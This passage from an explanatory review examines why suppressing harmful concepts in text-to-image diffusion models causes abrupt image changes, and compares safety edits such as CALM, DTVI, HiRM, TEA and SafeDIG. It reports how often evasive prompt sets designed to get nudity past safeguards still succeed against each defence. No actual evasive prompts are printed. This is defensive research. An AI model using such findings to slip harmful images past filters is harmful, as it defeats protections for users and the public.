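The measurements show that sensitivity can be enormous, with no sign of levelling off at any spacing examined. "Diverges" probably shouldn't be taken literally for the network itself, though, because a finite series of smooth operations has a finite sensitivity. Rounding errors may also matter at the smallest scales.

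A formula in the paper explains why it can grow so large. Suppose the images form two peaks at −1 and +1, each with a spread of s. Near the end of denoising, neighbouring paths at the midpoint move apart at the rate

λ = (k/2) · (1 + (1 − s²)/s⁴)

where k is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. For s = 0.5, λ is 6.5k. For s = 0.1, it is about 4,950k. The more distinct the two kinds of picture are, the more violently the denoiser separates starting points near the boundary.

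The sharp boundaries also depended on deterministic sampling. When the researchers added a little fresh noise during denoising, their CLIP-based map became smooth. A starting point near a boundary could now lead to either kind of picture, so the outcomes averaged out.

This is strong evidence that the denoiser can amplify tiny differences, but only indirect evidence about text edits. Editing the text doesn't change the starting noise, but it can move the boundaries around it. If these boundaries are as intricate as those on the maps, several could pass over the same seed as β rises, and the image could even return to an earlier composition. That would fit the several abrupt transitions Wang and colleagues mention, whereas the one-dimensional model allows only one.

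### Does the jump show that harm is part of the composition?

Wang and colleagues attribute the jump to harm embedded in the picture's structure. That explanation and the denoiser's commitment may both be right, because they address different parts of the change. Suppose the model has learned to associate nudity with full-length, front-facing poses. On their explanation, suppressing nudity then makes such poses less likely, which lowers w in the one-dimensional model. The denoiser still has to commit to one pose, so the image from a given seed changes all at once when the seed crosses a boundary.

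The suddenness is therefore weak evidence that harm is embedded in the composition, because harmless images of corgis and bagels show a similar pattern. The direction of the changes is better evidence. All three changes in the sexual example hid more of the woman's body, which would have had a one-in-eight chance of happening if each change were equally likely to hide or reveal more. This is suggestive, but it comes from one chosen sequence.

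The violent example, in which blood gradually changes to oil-like stains, fits both explanations. In Li and Chen's experiment, colour had a less sharp window than background, so the denoiser may be able to change the colour of a mark gradually but not a pose.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most informative test would repeat the sexual example with many seeds and small steps in β. If the jump comes from the encoder, it should happen at about the same β for every seed, because the conditioning embedding doesn't depend on the seed. If it comes from the denoiser's commitment, the β at which it happens should vary between seeds. Repeatedly halving the interval around a jump would locate it to within 0.001 after about ten pictures. A few evenly spaced pictures would still be needed, since there might be more than one jump for a given seed.

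Researchers should also suppress harmless concepts with edits of the same total size. For "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", they could suppress "riding", which affects the composition, and the red colour of the ground, which mostly doesn't. If suppressing "riding" causes equally sudden jumps, the jumps don't require harmful meaning. If harmful concepts cause many more jumps than harmless ones that affect the composition just as much, Wang and colleagues' explanation is more convincing.

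Researchers could first measure whether the conditioning embedding also changes suddenly at the jump. They could then interpolate linearly between the embeddings on either side, say at β = 0.68 and β = 0.69, which removes any unevenness that the encoder adds. If the picture still jumps partway along the line, the denoiser is amplifying a smooth change.

Comparing the two runs at each denoising step would show how the difference develops. If the encoder's output jumps, the denoiser's estimates should differ clearly from the first step. If the jump comes from the denoiser committing to one image, the difference should start small and grow rapidly around the critical window.

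Another test applies the edit only early or only late in denoising. Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, provide a formula that shows why the timing matters. When an unfinished image could become either of two pictures, the denoiser gives the first a weight of

1 / (1 + (B₂/B₁) · exp((S₁ − S₂)/(2σ²)))

S₁ and S₂ are the squared distances to the two pictures, σ is the noise level, and B₁ and B₂ can stand for how common the pictures are. For pictures at +1 and −1, the weights are equal at a balance point of −(σ²/2) · ln(B₁/B₂). If an edit changes the odds of +1 from 19:1 to 1:1, the balance point at σ = 1 moves from about −1.5 to 0, which affects many unfinished images. At σ = 0.1, it moves only from −0.015 to 0, and nearly all images are already close to +1 or −1. The same edit can therefore decide the outcome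 early in generation, when noise is high, and have almost no effect later.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto found a similar difference in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They started with a prompt for a golden retriever in a meadow and switched to one for a volcanic eruption after the estimated point of commitment. The picture still showed the dog, but with lava-like elements. When they reversed the prompts, the volcano remained and took on dog-like features.

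The sensitive steps can come late in denoising. In a small generator trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, Sakamoto and Sakamoto steered pictures towards airplanes during 10 of 250 steps, near the end. This produced an airplane 96% of the time, compared with 4% without steering. Steering during 11 earlier steps changed the pictures by about as much overall, but the share of airplanes stayed at 4%. Researchers would have to locate the sensitive steps in Stable Diffusion v1.4 before dividing its denoising into "early" and "late".

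Zhang and colleagues gave DiT-XL its class label only between t = 0.7 and t = 0.2, and it still generated a recognisable golden retriever. When they gave it the label only outside that range, the result was much worse. Researchers could adapt the suppression experiment in the same way, using the edited embedding during the sensitive steps and the original one at all other times, then doing the reverse.

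If the edit changes the woman's pose only when it acts during the sensitive steps, commitment is the likely cause of the jump. Applying the edit only after those steps would test whether harm is tied to the composition. If the woman keeps her pose but appears clothed, nudity can be removed without changing the composition. If she remains nude, the result is ambiguous, because the denoiser may respond too weakly to any text at that stage. Switching the prompt to "a woman in a coat" at the same step would help to resolve the ambiguity. If that prompt clothes her and the suppression edit doesn't, the problem is the edit rather than the composition.

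## Do such edits work as safeguards, and in newer image generators?

An edit can work as a safeguard if it stops harmful pictures and leaves harmless ones alone, even if no one knows why a pose changes at a particular β. Wang and colleagues warned that their edit often lowers image quality, so it isn't ready for this use. Four methods from 2026 adapt the idea. CALM and DTVI edit the encoder's output and then intervene again during denoising, HiRM retrains part of the encoder, and SafeDIG steers hidden states in newer generators.

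### Editing only where a prompt calls for it

Subtracting a harmful direction uniformly, as in the suppression experiment, changes every token of every prompt. CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues built after their analysis of entanglement, first decides whether to edit at all. It compares the prompt's pooled embedding x with 30 matched pairs for each of the seven I2P categories. For a harmful phrase u and its harmless partner b, it computes

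margin = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the harmful phrase. CALM combines the margins in each category into one score and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, it changes nothing.

For each selected category, CALM takes the matched-pair direction q, scaled to length one, and requires every token's output vector h to satisfy

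⟨q, h⟩ ≤ −0.05 ‖h‖

This boundary lies slightly on the harmless side of zero. CALM leaves a vector alone if it already meets the condition, and otherwise moves it by the smallest sufficient amount:

h* = h − (⟨q, h⟩ + 0.05 ‖h‖) · q

(With several categories, it looks for the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions.) The two states from the earlier arithmetic, with q = (0.6, 0.8), show how this differs from uniform subtraction:

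| State | Harm score | Uniform subtraction, β = 1 | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1.12, −0.84), score 0 | (0.97, −1.04), score −0.25 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2), score 0 | (1, −2), score −1 |

Unlike uniform subtraction, CALM leaves the harmless state alone.

The protection for harmless tokens is probably weaker than this example suggests. In 768 dimensions, two unrelated vectors usually have a cosine near zero, and CALM edits every token whose cosine with q is above −0.05. Once it has selected a category, it may therefore shift most of the prompt's tokens by around 5% of their length. If so, harmless prompts are protected mainly by the earlier decision not to edit, and that decision could go wrong when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. For example, CALM pairs "bleeding" with "redness", and a prompt about a surgeon with blood on her gloves may well be closer to "bleeding"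 than to "redness".

CALM's second stage works on the denoiser's noise estimates. Classifier-free guidance amplifies r, the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. CALM also runs the denoiser on harmful phrases and on their harmless partners, and uses the difference between those two estimates as a harmful direction g. With one selected category and g scaled to length one, the correction in each cell of the latent grid is

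r′ = r − 3 · max(0, ⟨r, g⟩) · g

CALM caps the correction at the length of r and applies it only in the first 30% of denoising steps, when the image's layout takes shape.

Park and colleagues tested CALM on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. It cut the prompts' success rates from 80%, 80% and 96% to 8%, 18% and 18%. On 379 I2P prompts covering all seven categories, the average share of pictures that an AI judge rated harmful fell from 38% to 16%. The CLIP score for pictures from ordinary MSCOCO captions barely changed, falling from 0.312 to 0.309. Their own analysis had identified safety-adjacent prompts as the ones at risk, but for these they show only selected pictures and no measurements.

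The results also depend somewhat on the matched pairs. When two other language models wrote the pairs, the success rates on the first set of evasive prompts were 4% and 1%, compared with 8% for the original pairs.

### Editing every prompt

*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) takes the opposite approach and edits all the token vectors of every prompt, including harmless ones. The paper argues for editing every prompt because a safeguard that must first recognise harmful prompts gives no protection when it misses one, and for editing every token vector because attention spreads harmful meaning over the whole sequence.

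DTVI's text edit has two steps. The first uses linear classifiers that separate each category of harm from the others. Each classifier gives one direction, and DTVI subtracts every token's projection onto all of these directions. The classifiers are not trained on harmless prompts, so the direction for violence reflects how violent prompts differ from hateful or sexual ones, not from peaceful ones. The directions should therefore largely miss whatever all the categories share. The second step compensates by subtracting the average difference between matched prompts such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". DTVI caps the total change at 10% of the embedding's length.

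During denoising, DTVI applies the cross-attention edit from CASteer (Gaintseva et al.) at a strength of 2. Subtracting twice a positive score reverses its sign, so a score of 3 becomes −3.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, DTVI removed an average of 89% of the harmful pictures across the seven I2P categories, ranging from 78% for harassment to 100% for hate. Harmless pictures still matched their captions fairly well, with a CLIP score of 30.7 instead of 31.3, but many looked different, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.43 from the unedited pictures. Tan and colleagues also tested SafeRedir, which edits only the prompts it classifies as unsafe, and measured a distance of 0.10. Averaged over four sets of sexual prompts, SafeRedir removed 89% of the harmful pictures and DTVI removed 94%.

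Editing everything gained about five percentage points here over the selective policy and changed harmless pictures far more. That may be reasonable for an operator who expects new kinds of evasive prompts, but the selective policy looks better for ordinary use.

### Retraining the encoder

Causal tracing had pointed to CLIP's first layer as the place to edit, but first-layer edits aimed at nudity damaged unrelated pictures. Lee and colleagues kept the first layer as the place to make changes and moved the goal to the last layer. Their method, HiRM, trains only the first layer's weights to minimise

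(1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − gₜ‖²

where T is the number of tokens, hₜ is the last layer's vector for token t, and gₜ is its target. In one version, the targets are random vectors. In the other, the target for nudity is zₜ − vₜ, where zₜ comes from a nudity-related prompt and vₜ is the difference between prompts with and without nudity. The familiar subtraction thus happens only during training, and generation takes no longer than before.

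To see whether the distant target mattered, they always trained the first layer but took the target from different places. These are some of the results with random targets, for 931 I2P prompts and 1,000 harmless captions:

| Where the training sets its target | Pictures with nudity | CLIP score on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8% | 31.0 |
| First layer, MLP output | 0.8% | 18.7 |
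| Last layer, MLP output | 13.1% | 30.0 |
| Last layer, attention output | 2.5% | 30.1 |

When the target was in the first layer, nudity almost disappeared, but harmless pictures no longer matched their captions. This fits evidence from Diffusion Lens that early layers hold parts that the encoder uses to build many different meanings. The last layer's attention output was a much better target.

The version with the subtracted target reduced nudity from 17.8% to 0.7% of pictures on the full I2P collection. It also reduced nudity from 96% to 1% on one set of evasive prompts and from 78% to 19% on a harder set. The CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 0.315 to 0.306.

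These strong results provide little evidence about whether nudity can be separated from the rest of a prompt, because a picture of something unrelated would also count as a success. Random targets worked nearly as well, leaving nudity in 1.0% of the I2P pictures, even though they do nothing to make the encoder preserve the woman, the room or anything else in the request.

It is also unsafe to rank HiRM against CALM from their separate papers, because their baselines differ. For unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 and prompts from the same evasive collection, Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 68% and Park and colleagues report 96%, although both used the nudity detector NudeNet.

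Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, also retrain only the text encoder. A small network, the discriminator, tries to tell the token vectors of harmful prompts from those of their harmless partners, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training goal keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to the originals. The paper proves a bound that explains why this could work:

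risk on harmful prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + d/2

The risk is the probability of a harmful picture, and d measures how well the best classifier in a suitable class can tell the embeddings of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. If no such classifier can tell them apart, d is zero. The denoiser then can't treat the two groups differently either, so harmful prompts are no riskier than harmless ones.

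Changing the text encoder can therefore be enough in principle, but the bound covers only prompts like those used to measure d, and evasive prompts may be quite different. The bound also applies to the whole conditioning embedding, whereas TEA's discriminator evaluates one token at a time. Two sets of embeddings can have similar individual tokens and still differ in how the tokens combine.

### Does editing the text alone suffice?

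CALM and DTVI both have a text stage and a denoiser stage, so researchers can test each stage alone. Park and colleagues did this with samples of 30 harmful prompts, averaging over three trials. The harmful prompts' success rate was 6.7% with both stages, 10.0% with only the text edit and 28.9% with only the denoiser correction. When they instead projected one fixed harmful subspace out of every prompt, the rate was 45.6%.

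In CALM, the text edit therefore accounts for most of the effect. The gap between 6.7% and 10.0% is one prompt in thirty, less than the variation between trials, so the contribution of the denoiser stage is uncertain.

DTVI gives a different answer. Tan and colleagues report the share of harmful pictures that each stage removed:

| Prompts | Text edit alone | Denoiser edit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
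| I2P, sexual | 80.0% | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| Evasive prompts, MMA-Diffusion | 55.6% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Evasive prompts, P4D | 27.0% | 68.8% | 86.7% |

The text edit did slightly better than the denoiser edit on prompts that ordinary users wrote, but much worse on evasive prompts. The two edits also seem to prevent different harmful pictures. If they acted independently on the I2P prompts, the text edit would leave 20% of the harmful pictures and the denoiser edit would leave 26% of those, or about 5% in total, which is almost exactly what remained when both were used. On the evasive prompts, the combination did better than independence would predict.

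The text edit also changed harmless pictures more, with an LPIPS distance of 0.40 compared with 0.26 for the denoiser edit.

Part of the disagreement between CALM and DTVI probably comes from how the text edits work. DTVI caps the size of its edit, which keeps the edit small for the most harmful prompts, and it also edits harmless prompts under the same cap. When Tan and colleagues relaxed the cap with both stages active, the share of harmful pictures removed rose from 68% to 93% over the range they tested, but harmless pictures also changed more. A stronger text edit might therefore also have worked better on its own.

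A denoiser stage can be useful even if the harm originates elsewhere. A cleaner test of the source would give the denoiser the embedding of the harmless partner prompt. If the picture were still harmful, the text encoder could not be the only source. Gong and colleagues think the prompt's wording is an unreliable guide, so their method, DSS, detects sensitive content in the denoiser's cross-attention features and corrects it there.

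### Steering diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use joint-attention denoisers called diffusion transformers. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeDIG, a method that can act in the text encoder or at different depths of the denoiser.

At each candidate position, the researchers subtract the activation for a harmful prompt from the activation for its harmless rewrite. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from a small number of features. To cover a new kind of harm with few examples, they keep the half of the autoencoder that detects features and retrain the half that turns features back into activations. During generation, one form of the edit moves an activation a part of the way towards the autoencoder's reconstruction â:

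a′ = a + α(â − a)

The default α in FLUX.1's denoiser is 0.2. The other form of edit pushes away from features associated with harm. Before training, a scoring rule selects the position and form predicted to be most reliable.

In the printed equations, the autoencoder is trained on differences between activations. During generation, however, the program has no matched prompt whose activations it could subtract, so it applies the autoencoder to whole activations. This makes it hard to say exactly which part of an activation the edit removes.

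Xue and colleagues generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt with FLUX.1 Dev, the open version of FLUX.1 that they tested. The three middle rows come from their comparison of fixed positions:

| Position of the edit | Harmful pictures | Prompts with at least one harmful picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 54.0% | – |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 56.0% | 1.4 |
| Denoiser, earlier blocks | 18.9% | 54.3% | 6.4 |
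| Denoiser, later blocks | 24.4% | 60.1% | 11.9 |
| Complete SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% | – |

The researchers conclude that the earlier denoiser blocks are the best place to steer. But steering the text encoder achieved most of the same reduction in harmful pictures relative to the unedited model, and its lower FID indicates that it disturbed the images less. None of the fixed positions reduced the share of prompts that gave at least one harmful picture in ten attempts. This matters for a safeguard because users can try again with a new seed.

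The complete method did reduce that share, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large it cut the rate of harmful pictures from 45.7% to 25.7%. The FLUX.1 pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, so the rates may differ at the sizes people normally use.

Harmful meaning also seems to have readable directions inside FLUX.1's denoiser. In *SafeRoPE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a harmful subspace for each of the denoiser's more than 1,000 attention heads. They scored each query or key vector by the share of its squared length that lay in that subspace. They kept a head only if scores above 0.7 were at least 50 percentage points more common for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

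SafeRoPE rotates the harmful part of a vector instead of subtracting it, which avoids the shrinking that uniform subtraction causes. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3), and the length remains 5. The separation between heads resembles what Wang and colleagues found in CLIP, but it occurs after the text encoder, in vectors used to generate the image.

### Do findings from CLIP carry over?

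Some of these edits do work. Park and colleagues measured a pattern of damage to harmful and harmless terms in CLIP, and the same pattern appeared in T5 and in the larger OpenCLIP encoder used in SDXL. All the terms changed more in T5, so a removal that is tolerable in CLIP might do more damage there.

The first-layer bottleneck is less likely to transfer, because causal tracing did not find it in T5 or in SDXL's pair of encoders. HiRM's test on FLUX.1 is inconclusive on this point because most of the text information bypassed the edit. Lee and colleagues replaced FLUX.1's CLIP encoder with the one they had retrained for Stable Diffusion and left T5 unchanged, but FLUX.1 gets its token vectors from T5 and only a pooled embedding from CLIP.

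Even so, the success rate on one set of evasive prompts fell from 88% to 38%, and the CLIP score on harmless captions stayed at 0.308. On I2P, the share of pictures containing nudity fell only from 4.5% to 3.2%. The pooled embedding evidently influences the picture in FLUX.1, unlike in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Combining HiRM with EraseAnything, which retrains FLUX.1's denoiser, lowered the success rate to 3%, compared with 29% for EraseAnything alone.

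TEA provides the main evidence for editing T5 itself. Farashah and colleagues report that evasive prompts succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with the denoiser frozen. This suggests that text edits can work in diffusion transformers, though TEA retrains the encoder rather than removing a single direction.

CALM has the widest test across generators. Park and colleagues recomputed its matched pairs with each generator's own encoder and used one set of evasive prompts for nudity. The CLIP scores compare the pictures with ordinary versions of those prompts:

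| Generator | Success rate, unprotected | With CALM | CLIP score, unprotected | With CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 79.7% | 7.6% | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| SDXL | 69.6% | 24.1% | 0.282 | 0.275 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 43.0% | 0.311 | 0.286 |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2% | 16.5% | 0.324 | 0.296 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 19.0% | 0.268 | 0.264 |

CALM reduced successes in every generator tested, by 90% in Stable Diffusion v1.4 but by only 41–69% in the others. It was weakest in FLUX.1, where text vectors keep changing after they leave the encoder. CALM's second stage also needs a separate noise estimate for an empty prompt, which FLUX.1 Dev normally runs without. Park and colleagues call the test preliminary and don't claim that the method works for every architecture. They didn't switch off each stage separately in the newer generators, so how much the text edit contributed there is unknown.

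### Language models as text encoders

The rows for SANA 1.5 and OmniGen2 are the most relevant to current systems because both generators encode prompts with language models. SANA 1.5 uses a Gemma model, and OmniGen2 uses a Qwen model that also accepts images. CALM's results suggest that matched pairs can give useful directions in the output of such encoders.

However, CALM doesn't edit the hidden states inside language-model encoders. Apparently no one has gradually suppressed a harmful direction inside such an encoder and watched the picture change in Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 or Z-Image, three recent generators that use one. Xue and colleagues tested Qwen-Image, but only without protection. On I2P, it produced harmful pictures 42% of the time, and 76% of the prompts produced at least one harmful picture in ten attempts.

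Researchers would have to adapt the CLIP experiment for language models, which have many more layers. They would also have to decide whether to edit the template words around each prompt, and then check whether the denoiser restores what the edit removed.

Image generators that build a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens need different interventions. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *OBLIVIATE* that applying an erasure method from diffusion models unchanged to these generators damaged ordinary image generation before it removed the target concept, because the runs with and without the prompt diverged into different partial pictures.
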